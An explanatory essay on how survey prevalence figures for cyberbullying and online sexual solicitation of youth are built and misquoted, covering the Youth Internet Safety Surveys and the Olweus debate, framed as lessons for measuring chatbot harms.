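# What contested cyberbullying prevalence estimates teach the measurement of chatbot harms

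## What a prevalence figure is and how a survey produces one

Cyberbullying is bullying through phones, social media and other electronic means. Researchers have surveyed young people about it for some two decades, often to estimate its prevalence. Prevalence is the share of a stated population that had a stated experience within a stated period. In *A thematic analysis of adolescents' perceptions of cyberbullying and cyberaggression* (2026), Smith, Rai and colleagues cite worldwide estimates for victims that range from 1.6% to 56.9%, and they attribute the range to differences in definitions, time frames and questionnaires. Crime research has had the same problem. In *Measurement Problems in Criminal Justice Research* (2003), the National Academies described surveys that looked alike but gave very different totals for rape and for the use of guns in self-defence.

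The problem now matters for AI chatbots, programs that hold a conversation in ordinary language. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about half of US adults use one. The first figures on how many users come to harm have started to appear. These figures have the same parts as cyberbullying figures and can mislead in the same ways.

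Even the word "chatbot" needs a definition. It covers all the products on Pew's list, which includes ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Character.ai, a service on which people talk to artificial characters. "AI assistant" is a narrower term for general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Neither term covers smart speakers or the AI summaries above search results, which Pew asked about separately. 60% of US adults say they read AI search summaries, so researchers who counted those as chatbots would report that at least 60% of adults are chatbot users.

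### The parts of the figure

A prevalence figure has six parts, and a headline usually gives two or three of them.

- The population is the group that the figure describes, such as the pupils of one school or the adults of one country.
- The base is the group that the percentage is a percentage of. It can be the whole population or a slice of it, for example only chatbot users, or only users who have already reported a problem.
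- The experience is whatever the question describes, from "a hurtful message" to "bullying".
- The recall window is the period that the question covers, such as the last 7 days, the last 12 months or a lifetime.
- The cut-off is the frequency or severity at which researchers count an answer as a case.
- The sample is the people who actually answered.

Suppose a class has 100 pupils, half of them girls, and we have a complete and accurate record of what happened to each pupil online. Seventy-five pupils have their own phone. In the last 12 months, 30 pupils, all of them phone owners, received at least one hurtful message, so 30% is a correct prevalence figure for the class. Each row of the table below changes only one part.

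| Part changed | What now counts | Pupils | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any hurtful message in the last 12 months, all pupils | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| Population | Girls only | 19 of 50 | 38% |
| Base | Only pupils with their own phone | 30 of 75 | 40% |
| Experience | Deliberate, repeated attacks by someone the pupil could not easily resist | 6 of 100 | 6% |
| Recall window | The last 30 days | 12 of 100 | 12% |
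| Recall window | Ever | 45 of 100 | 45% |
| Cut-off | At least two or three times a month | 9 of 100 | 9% |
| Sample | 40 pupils who volunteered after an assembly on online abuse | 20 of 40 | 50% |

Changing several parts together widens the gap. If only two of the six pupils in the "experience" row went through such attacks in the last 30 days, a strict researcher reports 2%. If all 45 pupils who ever received a hurtful message own phones, a generous researcher divides 45 by the 75 phone owners and reports 60% from the same events.

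The 50% in the last row is true of the 40 volunteers but wrong as an estimate for the class, because pupils with something to report were keener to take part. The other results are all correct answers to slightly different questions. When two published figures disagree, it helps to ask early whether one is mistaken or whether they measure different things.

The cut-off behind a prevalence figure is easy to miss. *Bullying and Cyberbullying in Childhood and Adolescence* (Shahrour and Ibrahim, 2026) gives two results from the 2021–2022 round of Health Behaviour in School-aged Children, a cross-national survey: 11% of pupils reported bullying at school, and 15% reported cyberbullying. The 11% includes only pupils who experienced it at least two or three times a month over the previous couple of months, while the 15% also includes pupils who experienced it once or twice in that whole period.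 Because the cut-offs differ, comparing the two figures doesn't show whether bullying at school or cyberbullying is more common.

### What counts as bullying

Most definitions of bullying go back to the psychologist Dan Olweus, who separated it from other aggression by three criteria: the aggressor intends harm, the aggression happens repeatedly, and the aggressor has more power than the target. These criteria are fairly concrete in a playground. Thomas, Connor and Scott (2015) write in *Integrating Traditional Bullying and Cyberbullying* that power there can come from size and strength, from popularity, or from a group picking on one person. All three criteria are harder to apply online.

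Intent is hard to judge from an online message. The target can't see the sender's face or hear their tone of voice, so a message the sender thought was funny can come across as an attack (Kasturiratna, Hartanto and colleagues, 2024, *Umbrella review of meta-analyses on the risk factors, protective factors, consequences*). A survey respondent asked whether someone "meant to hurt" them is therefore guessing. Some researchers would infer intent from the sender's persistence, or from what a reasonable person would conclude.

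Repetition is hard to count online. Suppose a pupil posts one humiliating photo, 200 schoolmates see it and 30 of them forward it. That could count as one incident, 30 or 200, and the answer option "two or three times a month" does not fit any of these. Thomas and colleagues review focus groups in which adolescents wanted repetition before they would call a private message cyberbullying, but accepted a single public act. A UNESCO Chair's 2024 revision of the definition takes a similar approach. As *Adolescents Suffering from Long-term Cyberbullying Victimisation* describes it, a target can perceive aggression as repeated because it is frequent or because its effects are severe.

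Physical strength does not give an attacker power over a target online. Researchers have proposed technical skill as the online equivalent, but Kasturiratna and colleagues doubt that it gives much advantage now that platforms are so easy to use. Anonymity can give the attacker more power, and so can having the target's private pictures. But a target who can end the episode by blocking the sender is arguably not the weaker party.

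Researchers turn these ideas into questions in two main ways. A definition-based question gives respondents a definition and asks whether it matches something that has happened to them. A behaviour list names specific acts, such as receiving threats or finding rumours about oneself online, and usually leaves out the word "bullying". A single "yes" may be enough to count the respondent as a case. Thomas and colleagues point out that a definition gives everyone the same concept, while a list avoids the stigma of calling oneself a victim. But a list often ignores intent and power, so it also counts quarrels between equals, which raises the rate.

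Surveys that give respondents a definition do not always use Olweus's. *Cyberbullying definitions and measurements in children and adolescents* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 studies and found that 11 gave respondents a definition. Those 11 studies used seven different definitions. All seven included intent to harm, four mentioned repetition and only two mentioned an imbalance of power. Two "definition-based" surveys can therefore measure different things.

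Some researchers now prefer the broader term "cyberaggression", which does not require repetition or a power imbalance. Smith and colleagues note that this wider category tends to give higher rates than cyberbullying in the same samples, as one would expect. To find out how much of a gap between two rates comes from wording alone, researchers can run a split-form experiment, in which they randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question and compare the answers.

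Olweus's scheme is even harder to apply to chatbots. When a chatbot gives bad advice, there may be no one who intended harm, and there is no peer group in which one side outranks the other. A survey question about chatbots probably has to describe what the user saw, or what happened as a result, and leave out motive.

### Exposure and harm

Exposure and harm are different quantities. Exposure means encountering a risky message, image or chatbot answer, whether or not any damage follows. Harm means distress, loss or impairment that results from an exposure. A person who reads a wrong medicine dose in a chatbot's answer has been exposed, even if they check the packet and take the right amount. If they take the wrong dose and fall ill, they have also been harmed.

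Exposure figures can be much larger than harm figures. Some of the research that Thomas and colleagues review found that many targets of cyberbullying felt no distress or could easily block the harasser. If hurtful messages upset 10 of the 30 pupils who received them in the invented class, exposure is 30% and harm is 10%. A careless writer could divide the 10 by the 30 and report that "one in three" suffered harm, which is true of the pupils who received messages but far too high for the class.

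Acts outside the definition of bullying can still be serious. A single threat to publish a sexual image may not count as bullying because it isn't repeated, but Shahrour and Ibrahim stress that it can call for urgent care.

Harm is also harder to ask about, because "followed from" is a claim about cause. According to Kasturiratna and colleagues, cyberbullying worsens psychological problems, and people who already have such problems are more likely to become targets. An anxious pupil who says a cruel message made them feel worse may be right. But neither the pupil nor researchers with a single survey can compare how the pupil felt that month with how they would have felt without the message.

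### Memory and mistaken answers

Researchers have not settled on a recall window. Among the 17 questionnaires that Zhang and colleagues catalogued, the windows range from the last 7 days to a lifetime. The window in one Italian questionnaire begins at the start of the school year, so it grows from a few weeks in October to most of a year by June.

A longer window catches more events, but respondents also misplace events in time. Telescoping means remembering an event as more recent than it was, and so reporting it in a window where it does not belong. Someone listing the past week's meals may include a roast from nine days ago. *Telescoping causes overstatement in recalled food consumption* (2020) tested this in Ethiopia by randomly assigning households to one interview or two. With two interviews, the first visit marked the start of the recall period. Households without that marker overstated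 what they had eaten. Interviewers on crime surveys can make a similar check by comparing a new report with what the same person told them six months earlier.

Misdating events distorts a count more when the window is short. Suppose respondents include events from up to ten days before the window starts. A 7-day window then covers 17 days, and if events happen at a steady rate, the count more than doubles. The same error adds about 3% to a 12-month count.

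Other wrong answers come from misreading the question, hurry, embarrassment or mischief. Three terms describe how accurate the answers to a question are. Sensitivity is the share of people with the experience who answer "yes". Specificity is the share of people without the experience who answer "no". Positive predictive value is the share of "yes" answers that are true cases. It can be low even when sensitivity and specificity are high, just as a good smoke alarm can go off mostly for burnt toast because fires are rare. When a survey asks about a rare experience, most people don't have it, so even a small rate of error among them can produce more false "yes" answers than true ones.

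### Who answers

Researchers draw a probability sample at random from a list covering the population, so that each member has a known chance of selection. The simplest example is pulling names from a hat that holds everyone's name. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take surveys. They may not represent the population, just as diners who choose to write restaurant reviews may not represent all diners.

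Pew's panel is an example of a probability sample. Pew mails invitations to randomly chosen addresses from a US Postal Service file, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and within each household it selects the adult with the next birthday. For the February 2026 survey on AI, 5,119 of the 5,854 panel members whom Pew approached took part, a response rate of 87%. However, most people ignore the original recruitment survey, some who answer it decline to join the panel, and many members later drop out. The response rate is 3% when these losses are included.

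In a probability sample, chance decides whom the researchers invite, so people with a grievance or a taste for surveys cannot volunteer. Many of those invited may still not reply. Pew weights the answers so that the respondents match the population on age, education and other known traits, but weighting cannot fully correct for differences that nobody measured. The result could still be off if, for example, people who had a bad time with a chatbot were unusually willing or reluctant to fill in a survey about AI.

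Pew gives a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points for this survey. That margin covers chance differences between the sample and the population, but Gottfried and colleagues warn that question wording can also introduce error. Good sampling has not made cyberbullying estimates agree. *Cyberbullying and Associated Factors in Member Countries of the European Union*, a review limited to studies with representative samples, still found victimisation rates from 2.8% to 31.5%.

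## The "one in five" figure for online sexual solicitation

In 2000, researchers reported that about one in five young internet users in the United States had received an unwanted sexual solicitation or approach online in the past year. Politicians and journalists later turned this into the claim that predators had approached one in five children. The original figure measured exposure, using a broad definition of solicitation.

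The figure came from the first Youth Internet Safety Survey, which Congress funded through the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. David Finkelhor, Kimberly Mitchell and Janis Wolak of the University of New Hampshire ran it. Between August 1999 and February 2000, interviewers telephoned a national sample of 1,501 people aged 10 to 17 who had used the internet at least once a month for the past six months. They spoke first to a parent and then, with the parent's permission, to the child in the household who used the internet most often. Most questions needed only a short answer, so that anyone listening in would learn little.

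### What the survey counted

The full account of the results, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children's *Online Victimization*, prints the questions. Three dealt directly with solicitation in the past year: whether anyone on the internet had tried to get the young person "to talk online about sex when you did not want to", had asked for sexual information about them, "like what your body looks like or sexual things you have done", or had asked them "to do something sexual that you did not want to do". The researchers also counted sexual overtures that came up when they asked about close online friendships with adults or about people who encouraged the young person to run away from home.

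After a "yes," interviewers asked follow-up questions, and the researchers counted the answer only if it met a definition. The definition covered any request from an adult, and any unwanted request from another young person, for sexual activity, sexual talk or personal sexual information.

This category is very wide, and every case in it counts equally toward the 19%. One 13-year-old girl told the interviewer that someone had asked for her bra size. A 15-year-old girl described an older man who kept bothering her, asked whether she was a virgin and wanted to meet her.

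The researchers also published narrower figures. They called a solicitation "distressing" if it left the young person very or extremely upset or afraid, and "aggressive" if the solicitor made or attempted offline contact by phone, by post or in person. The approximate figures in the table below come from applying their breakdown of incidents to the whole sample.

| What counts as a case | Share of the 1,501 young users |
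|---|---|
| Any solicitation or approach | 19% |
| A distressing solicitation | 5% |
| A solicitation from someone the young person took to be an adult | about 5% |
| An aggressive solicitation | 3% |
| An aggressive solicitation from an apparent adult | about 1% |
| A solicitation from someone apparently over 25 | under 1% |
| A solicitation that led to sexual contact or assault | none |

The rows on adults are uncertain because the young people had almost never met the solicitor. They said 48% of solicitors were under 18 and 24% were 18 or older, and they could not give an age for 27%. Even if every solicitor of unknown age was an adult, adults solicited only about 10% of the sample, half of the "one in five" figure.

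The zero in the last row also needs careful interpretation. If 0.2% of young users had been sexually assaulted in this way, a random sample of 1,501 would still include none of them about one time in twenty. Among the roughly 24 million regular users in the age group, 0.2% is nearly 48,000 people. The researchers stated clearly that such crimes happened and that their survey was too small to count them.

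About a quarter of the incidents were distressing, and even that may overstate how upsetting a typical solicitation was. When a young person had several incidents of one kind, interviewers asked about the most bothersome one. A teenager with one frightening message and ten silly ones would have described the frightening one.

### How the figure changed as people repeated it

By 2006 "one in five" was a standard line in American politics and television. In a speech that April, Attorney General Alberto Gonzales cited "one study" for the claim that "one child in every five is solicited online" (*Prepared Remarks of Attorney General Alberto R. Gonzales at the National Center*, 2006). In the next sentence he cited an estimate from the television programme *Dateline* that 50,000 predators were on the internet at any given time, and he went on to call it astonishing "how many predators there are".

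Journalists explicitly linked the figure to predators. Radford (2006), in *Predator Panic*, quotes an ABC News report from that May: "One in five children is now approached by online predators." He also traced the 50,000 figure to *Dateline*, whose presenter, Chris Hansen, admitted that he had no source for it. FAIR's *The Online Predator Scare* quotes Hansen as writing that one in five children online "is solicited for sex by an adult".

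In July the figure appeared in a bill, the Deleting Online Predators Act, which would have made schools and libraries that received federal internet subsidies restrict children's access to social networking sites and chatrooms. The debate is in the Congressional Record's *Deleting Online Predators Act of 2006* (2006). The bill's first finding, on how sexual predators approach minors, credited "one in five" to the Attorney General. One supporter applied the figure to every child in America. The House passed the bill by a large majority, but it never became law. CRIN's news item on the vote, *Chatrooms may be banned in US schools to combat sexual predators*, called the figure an FBI estimate. The figure came from a university telephone survey, and each new attribution made it sound more like a count of crimes.

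The figure changed in several ways as people repeated it. By far the most serious change was that unwanted sexual talk became an approach by a predator. Some reports on chatbots now make a similar jump from figures on use to claims about harm. The base also changed, from regular internet users to all children. Regular users made up about three-quarters of Americans aged 10 to 17 at the time, so if nobody else received a solicitation, the rate for the whole age group was about 14%. People also dropped the recall window, but that error can only make the figure too low, because the 19% covers a single year and the share of young people who had ever received a solicitation must have been at least as high.

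The 2000 report was partly to blame, along with the press. "Sexual solicitation" sounds like a crime, but the researchers chose it as the label for a category that included rude questions from classmates. The report opens with messages from a senator and from the National Center's president, and the senator wrote of people who use the internet to "prey upon" children. A few pages later, the researchers warned that many solicitors did not fit the stereotype of the older male predator, but a hurried reader would already have formed an impression.

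Critics of the scare also made mistakes. FAIR reported that 82% of solicitations came from other minors, but the survey's figure was 48%. The 82% may come from the second survey, where it is the share of minors among only those solicitors the young person already knew offline.

### The correction of "one in seven"

The New Hampshire team repeated the survey with 1,500 new respondents between March and June 2005, and 13%, or about one in seven, had received a solicitation. In another speech in August 2006, *Prepared Remarks of Attorney General Alberto R. Gonzales* (2006), Gonzales welcomed the fall but called the new figure "one in seven too many". He also described aggressive solicitors as "the most depraved of the pedophiles", although the young people in the survey reported that 44% of those solicitors were under 18.

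In 2007 the researchers published a correction for people who were quoting the 13%. They explained who the solicitors were, what they had said and how the young people had reacted, and recommended three narrower figures instead. The data for each point are in the survey's main report, Wolak, Mitchell and Finkelhor (2006), *Online Victimization of Youth*.

The young people believed that 43% of solicitors were under 18 and 39% were adults, most of whom were 25 or younger. These ages were often guesses, since 85% of recipients whose contact was entirely online were at best somewhat certain of the solicitor's age. The young people already knew 14% of solicitors in person, and most of these were other teenagers.

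Many of the messages were questions about the young person's body or sexual experience, or invitations to "cybersex" (an explicit online conversation). About half of the incidents were neither aggressive nor distressing. In 27% of incidents, however, the solicitor asked for a sexual photograph. Asking a minor for such a photograph can amount to soliciting child sexual abuse material, regardless of who asks.

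Two-thirds of the young people were not particularly upset or frightened. Most ended the contact themselves by blocking the person or leaving the site. Others told the person to stop or ignored the message. More than half told nobody about it.

The three figures that the researchers preferred were these, each as a share of all young internet users in the survey:

- 4% received an aggressive solicitation.
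- 4% received a solicitation that left them very or extremely upset or afraid.
- 4% received a request for a sexual photograph of themselves.

These groups overlap, so their percentages can't be added to get 12%. For example, 2% of young users had a solicitation that was both aggressive and distressing, so about 6% had one that was aggressive, distressing or both. Two girls in the sample, aged 15 and 16, had suffered a sexual assault or an attempted rape by a man they met online. Two cases in 1,500 are too few for a reliable rate, but they are a reason not to conclude from the correction that nothing serious was happening.

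### Why the figure fell

By the third survey, in 2010, the share reporting an unwanted solicitation had fallen to 9%. *Trends in Youth Internet Victimization* (Jones, Mitchell and Finkelhor, 2012) compared all three surveys. The main results given here come from *Declines in 2 online risks for youth* (Collier, 2011), and the figures for 2000 come from the earlier reports.

| Experience in the past year | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 |
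|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted sexual solicitation | 19% | 13% | 9% |
| Unwanted exposure to sexual images | 25% | 34% | 23% |
| Online harassment | 6% | 9% | 11% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the fall in solicitations, because samples of about 1,500 rarely differ by six points, or even four, through luck alone. Changed wording is also unlikely to explain the first drop, since Wolak and colleagues kept the same methods and most of the same questions. Young people were not spending less time online either, as the share who went online five to seven days a week rose from 31% to 49% between the first two surveys.

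Reports of unwanted sexual images rose by nine points between 2000 and 2005, so the drop in reported solicitation over those years probably wasn't caused by young people becoming less willing to talk about sex with a stranger on the phone. That explanation is harder to rule out for the second drop, because from 2005 to 2010 both sexual measures fell and only harassment rose. Growing reluctance to discuss sexual matters, or a higher threshold for what seemed worth mentioning, could have contributed to that drop.

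The best evidence on the first drop is that essentially all of it took place in chatrooms. Chatrooms accounted for 65% of incidents in the first survey and 37% in the second. Multiplying these shares by the overall rates shows that solicitations in chatrooms fell from about 12% of young users to about 5%, while solicitations everywhere else stayed at about 7% or 8%. Over the same years, the share of young users who visited chatrooms fell from 56% to 30%, and the share who communicated online with people they didn't know in person fell from 40% to 34%. Teenagers in focus groups told the researchers that chatrooms were unpleasant and attracted unsavoury people.

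Safety campaigns may have taught them this, as Gonzales roughly suggested, or they may have learned it on their own. They may also have found something they preferred to do online, such as instant messaging with friends. The surveys can't separate these explanations.

By 2010 most solicitations came through social networking sites, according to Lema, Mitchell and colleagues (2013). Fewer young people received several in a year, and a larger share came from people they already knew. Collier quotes a safety specialist's guess that teenagers who talk mostly to known friends get fewer unexpected sexual comments, and that senders now worry about the recipient sharing the message. Both ideas are plausible, but nobody had tested them.

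The broad figure can fall without a fall in serious cases. Between 2000 and 2005, aggressive solicitations went from 3% to 4% and distressing ones from 5% to 4%, and neither change was statistically significant. The decline was mostly in milder approaches. Anyone who had used the 19% as a measure of danger would have concluded that the internet had become about a third safer, even though the rates of the most serious cases had hardly changed.

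### Harassment in the same surveys

Harassment moved in the opposite direction. Interviewers asked whether the young person had felt "worried or threatened because someone was bothering or harassing you online", and whether anyone had used the internet to threaten or embarrass them by posting or sending messages about them for others to see. These questions measure something closer to cyberaggression than to bullying in Olweus's sense. The first question also mixes exposure with harm, because a teenager who received insults and laughed them off could truthfully answer "no".

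Jones, Mitchell and Finkelhor (2013), in *Online Harassment in Context*, found that the rise from 6% to 11% came mainly from indirect harassment, in which someone posts or sends comments about the young person to other people. They attribute the rise to changes in how young people used the internet. Girls in particular were communicating with friends online much more, so offline quarrels had more chances to continue there.

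Young people's admissions of harassing others suggest that online harassment really did increase between the first two surveys. The share who admitted making rude or nasty comments to someone online doubled from 14% to 28%, and the share who had used the internet to harass or embarrass someone they were angry with rose from 1% to 9%. Greater awareness of harassment could have made young people readier to report being targets, but it is less likely to explain why more of them admitted harassing others.

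### Asking about exposure first and harm second

The European research network EU Kids Online made the distinction between exposure and harm central to its 2010 survey. Its researchers sampled households at random in 25 countries and interviewed about 25,000 internet users aged 9 to 16 at home, letting them answer the sensitive questions privately.

For each of the main risks, the researchers asked children whether they had come across it in the past 12 months. Children who had were then asked whether it had bothered them, meaning that it made them feel uncomfortable or upset, or feel that they shouldn't have seen it. Those who said "yes" rated how upset they had been. 14% of children had seen sexual images online, and about a third of those children had been bothered. By this low threshold, between 4% and 5% of all children had been harmed.

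The New Hampshire researchers had already used the two-step question when they asked about distress, but EU Kids Online asked it across a range of very different risks and made the pair of answers its main result. In a passage that Collier quotes, the European researchers compared going online to riding a bike or crossing the road, where there is a risk of harm but actual harm is "fairly rare".

The two projects set different cut-offs for harm. The European project counted children who were "bothered", which includes mild discomfort, but the American researchers counted only young people who were very or extremely upset or afraid. The European figure also concerns images, while the American figure concerns solicitations. Comparing the European third with the American quarter therefore can't show which group of children suffered more.

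### The case for counting broadly

The researchers did not regard 19% as a mistake. In the 2000 report they asked readers to imagine a workplace where a fifth of the staff received sexual solicitations every year. That workplace "would be in serious trouble", and nobody would excuse the solicitations on the grounds that most of the staff had shrugged them off. The comparison holds even though many of the people soliciting were teenagers, because sexual harassment at work includes harassment by colleagues.

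Exposure also matters for prevention. If several million young people receive solicitations each year and a tiny fraction of those lead to an assault, there are still thousands of assaults. A survey of 1,500 people cannot measure that fraction, but it can show who receives solicitations and where, information that people running chatrooms or planning school lessons need. Instagram's later survey question about unwanted advances has a similar use.

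Children may also under-report distress. The researchers acknowledged that young people might not be fully candid about a sensitive subject on the phone, and those in the first survey had told nobody about half of the solicitations before the interview. Some of that silence was probably embarrassment. A 14-year-old boy who has told nobody about a message may not tell an interviewer that it scared him, though the surveys did not measure how often this happened. An average can also hide the children who cope worst. Those aged 10 to 13 were 22% of the young people who received solicitations in the first survey, but they reported 37% of the distressing episodes.

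The most persuasive argument, to my mind at least as the evidence stands, is that distress is an incomplete measure of harm.

 

In the second survey, eight young people described close online relationships with adults that had a sexual side, and four of them, all aged 17, had sexual contact with adults in their early twenties. Wolak and colleagues counted all eight as solicitations, whether or not the young person was upset. They had good reason to, because earlier research on sex crimes that began online had found that offenders seldom used deceit or violence and more often appealed to a teenager's interest in romance and sex. A young person in such a relationship may truthfully say that nothing upset them, so a survey that counted only upset children would miss some of the cases that most concern the police.

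## The dispute over whether cyberbullying is rare or common

In 2012 Dan Olweus, whose three criteria lie behind most definitions of bullying, argued in a journal article, *Cyberbullying: An Overrated Phenomenon?*, that researchers and journalists had overrated cyberbullying. He repeated the argument that August at the convention of the American Psychological Association. Claims that cyberbullying had risen dramatically and was now the big bullying problem in schools were "largely exaggerated", he said, as quoted in Medical Xpress' *Cyberbullying less frequent than traditional bullying, according to international studies* (2012). Other researchers replied in the same issue of the journal, disagreeing partly about the numbers and partly about what "cyberbullying" should mean.

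Newspapers often covered cyberbullying in alarming terms. Peter K. Smith, a psychologist at Goldsmiths who chaired a European research network on cyberbullying, described the network's study of 1,599 articles from 43 daily newspapers in eight countries. The papers ran 34 articles on the subject in 2004 and 295 in 2011. The researchers rated 52.5% of the articles mainly about cyberbullying as alarming and 6.5% as reassuring.

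### Olweus's evidence

Olweus's largest data set came from 450,490 pupils in 1,349 American schools, who answered questionnaires between 2007 and 2010. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Overreacting to Cyberbullies?*, on average 17.6% of pupils reported being bullied verbally and 4.5% reported being cyberbullied. Fewer admitted bullying others, 9.6% verbally and 2.8% electronically. Shah (2012), in *Researchers*, gives similar figures for about 9,000 pupils at 41 Norwegian schools, where roughly 11% reported verbal bullying and 3.4% cyberbullying. Olweus found no significant change in cyberbullying over time in any of his data, although more and more young people had phones and social media accounts.

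He also found that cyberbullying had created few new victims. Of the American pupils who reported being cyberbullied, 88% had also been bullied in at least one other way, leaving about 0.5% of all pupils who were bullied only online. Olweus warned that researchers would struggle to study this group. A survey of 1,500 pupils would include about eight of them.

Although 88% of pupils bullied online also reported another form of bullying, most pupils bullied in person did not report cyberbullying. Even if everyone in that 88% had been verbally bullied, they would make up fewer than one in four verbally bullied pupils.

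Olweus concluded that electronic media are one more way to carry on a general pattern of bullying, and that most online episodes probably start at school. He advised schools to focus mostly on traditional bullying. He also suggested that they investigate a few online cases thoroughly and tell pupils the results without naming anyone, so that would-be bullies expect to be caught. He had a stake in this advice because he had designed a school anti-bullying programme, but the survey results don't depend on his advice.

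### Why his questionnaire gives low figures

In his questionnaire, Olweus defined bullying before asking pupils about it over the past couple of months, and reminded them that friendly or playful teasing did not count. He classified pupils as victims only if they reported being bullied at least two or three times a month. Cyberbullying was one item in a general survey of bullying, so pupils who reached it had probably been thinking about bullying at school and may not have thought of a nasty message from a stranger.

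Suppose a girl's former friend posts one humiliating picture of her in October. If she fills in this questionnaire in November, she answers "once or twice" and Olweus doesn't count her. By the following autumn, the incident is outside the recall window. A researcher who asks whether anyone has ever done this to her will count her both times, and every year until she leaves school.

Olweus had a reason for each of these choices. If bullying is repeated by definition, a survey that counts single acts measures something other than bullying. He also considered the objection that one embarrassing photograph seen by a whole school may hurt as much as weeks of insults. As a check, he included pupils with only one or two incidents, and the group bullied only online still seemed very small.

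The comparison between 17.6% and 4.5% is more robust than either figure alone, because both use the same window and cut-off. A looser questionnaire would probably raise both rates, but perhaps not in proportion. A cut-off based on frequency suits insults in a corridor, which happen one at a time, better than a post that stays up for a month. The large sample doesn't fix this, because single incidents are excluded however many people answer the question.

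### The replies

Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, who run the Cyberbullying Research Center in the United States, called their reply *Cyberbullying: Neither an Epidemic nor a Rarity*. Collier (2013), in *Cyberbullying 'neither an epidemic nor a rarity'*, reported the figures that Patchin set against Olweus's. The share of pupils who had experienced cyberbullying ranged from 18.8% to 29.2% across the center's last six surveys and averaged 23.9%, more than five times Olweus's American figure.

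Much of this contradiction disappears once the recall windows are visible. Patchin and Hinduja (2019) published the results of each of their surveys for two windows, and the six that match Patchin's range and average are these:

| Survey | Ever | Last 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| District A, 2007 | 18.8% | 10.4% |
| District A, 2009 | 21.5% | 7.0% |
| District B, 2009 | 24.2% | 8.3% |
| District C, 2009–10 | 28.7% | 8.7% |
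| District A, 2010 | 20.8% | 7.5% |
| District D, 2011 | 29.2% | 7.3% |
| Average | 23.9% | 8.2% |

The 23.9% is a lifetime figure. The average for the same pupils over the last 30 days is 8.2%, less than twice Olweus's 4.5%. His window was longer than 30 days, so it can't explain the remaining gap, which must come from other differences, such as his stricter cut-off, the wording or the choice of schools. The choice of schools could matter a good deal, because the surveys Collier describes as nationwide came from four school districts.

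The two sides also seemed to disagree about the trend. Patchin thought early evidence pointed to an increase, and cited the rise in online harassment in the New Hampshire surveys. Olweus had claimed only that there was no marked rise over the previous five or six years. Most of the New Hampshire increase came before 2005, so both men could be right. Patchin and Hinduja surveyed District A three times, but the results don't resolve the disagreement. Between 2007 and 2010, the district's lifetime rate rose by two points and its 30-day rate fell by about three.

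Patchin largely agreed with Olweus on other points. He accepted that cyberbullying is not completely distinct from older kinds of bullying, and that most teenagers who bully online also do it at school. In *Cyberbullying myths and realities*, Sabella, Patchin and Hinduja (2013) checked popular claims about cyberbullying against the research and classed several as myths. They objected to calling cyberbullying rare, but did not want to call it an epidemic either.

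Peter Smith also replied to Olweus, and soon afterwards he set out a position consistent with both sets of numbers. He wrote that more than 20% of young people may report occasional or one-off incidents, but only about 5% report serious, recent or repeated ones. He pointed out that many studies with high rates had asked whether someone had "ever" experienced cyberbullying, even once. He thought that researchers who do not check for repetition and an imbalance of power are probably measuring cyberaggression rather than cyberbullying, though he admitted that both criteria are awkward to apply online.

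Peter Smith agreed that cyberbullying had grown early in the century as phones and internet access spread, and that the evidence for a rapid recent rise was weak. But he noted that traditional bullying had declined in many countries over the previous decade while cyberbullying held steady. Where that happens, the online share of all bullying grows even though the online rate hasn't changed, which Olweus's argument tends to obscure. Smith also judged the effects on victims to be comparable to those of offline bullying.

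Menesini (2012), in *Cyberbullying*, the third reply, took up the conceptual question of whether cyberbullying is one type of bullying or a distinct phenomenon.

In his rejoinder, *Comments on cyberbullying article*, Olweus (2012) maintained that cyberbullying is infrequent and had not increased markedly, and noted that at least one of his critics supported him. He also asked for more care in research on its effects. If nearly nine in ten victims of cyberbullying are also bullied in other ways, comparing them with other pupils will partly measure the effects of the offline bullying. Researchers have to separate the two before they can say how much damage the cyberbullying did.

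He was still making the argument in 2018, in *Some problems with cyberbullying research*, a paper with Susan Limber that the National Elf Service appraised in *Cyberbullying research*. Olweus and Limber wanted researchers to treat cyberbullying as a form of bullying, like verbal and physical bullying, and to measure it in a survey about bullying. Otherwise, they argued, findings about bullying would get mixed up with findings about online aggression in general. Smith and colleagues report that Olweus and Limber warned against using "cyberbullying" as a blanket term.

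### Facts and definitions

Some of these questions are factual. Researchers can ask the same pupils about online and offline bullying, using the same time window and cut-off, to see which is more common. They can repeat one questionnaire for ten years to see whether the rates change. Whether cyberbullying adds to the harm of offline bullying is also a factual question, though hard to answer. The two sides were fairly close on most of the facts by 2013, and Olweus's data don't contradict the finding that a fifth or more of pupils had experienced cyberbullying at some time in their lives.

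Whether a single cruel post should count as cyberbullying depends on what people want to use the term for, so surveys cannot settle it. A narrow definition separates sustained persecution from a single rude remark, which matters to a school deciding which pupils need help first. It also lets researchers compare new results with decades of work on bullying. A broad definition counts serious single acts and does not require researchers to judge who has more power online.

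Researchers have not agreed on a definition of cyberbullying. Smith and colleagues cite a count of 24 different definitions published between 2012 and 2017, only half of which came with any explanation of how the researchers had arrived at them. A later review found 43 definitions published between 2000 and 2024. Repetition and power imbalance were among the elements those definitions specified least consistently.

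Kasturiratna and colleagues, who collected 56 meta-analyses on the victims of cyberbullying, defined it very broadly as any aggressive or bullying behaviour towards a person or group by electronic means. They explicitly included sexual blackmail, online exclusion and abuse by a dating partner. Olweus would have classified many of those acts as something else. The National Academies' *Preventing Bullying Through Science, Policy, and Practice* (2016) was closer to his view. It treated cyberbullying and traditional bullying within one framework, because they share risk factors and consequences and some programmes work on both, but it warned that a definition written for traditional bullying may not fully apply online.

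Calling cyberbullying "rare" is also a judgement. In a school of 1,000 pupils, 4.5% is 45 children who have been bullied online repeatedly in the past couple of months. A head teacher might reasonably call that both a low rate and a serious problem.

### Reviews and their averages

Reviewers tried to settle how common cyberbullying is by collecting as many surveys as they could. Selkie and colleagues (2015) reviewed studies of American pupils aged 10 to 19 and found victimisation rates from 3% to 72% and perpetration rates from 1% to 41% (cited in Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2021, *Cyberbullying Among Adolescents and Children*). Differences between national cultures can't be the main cause of such a wide spread within one country.

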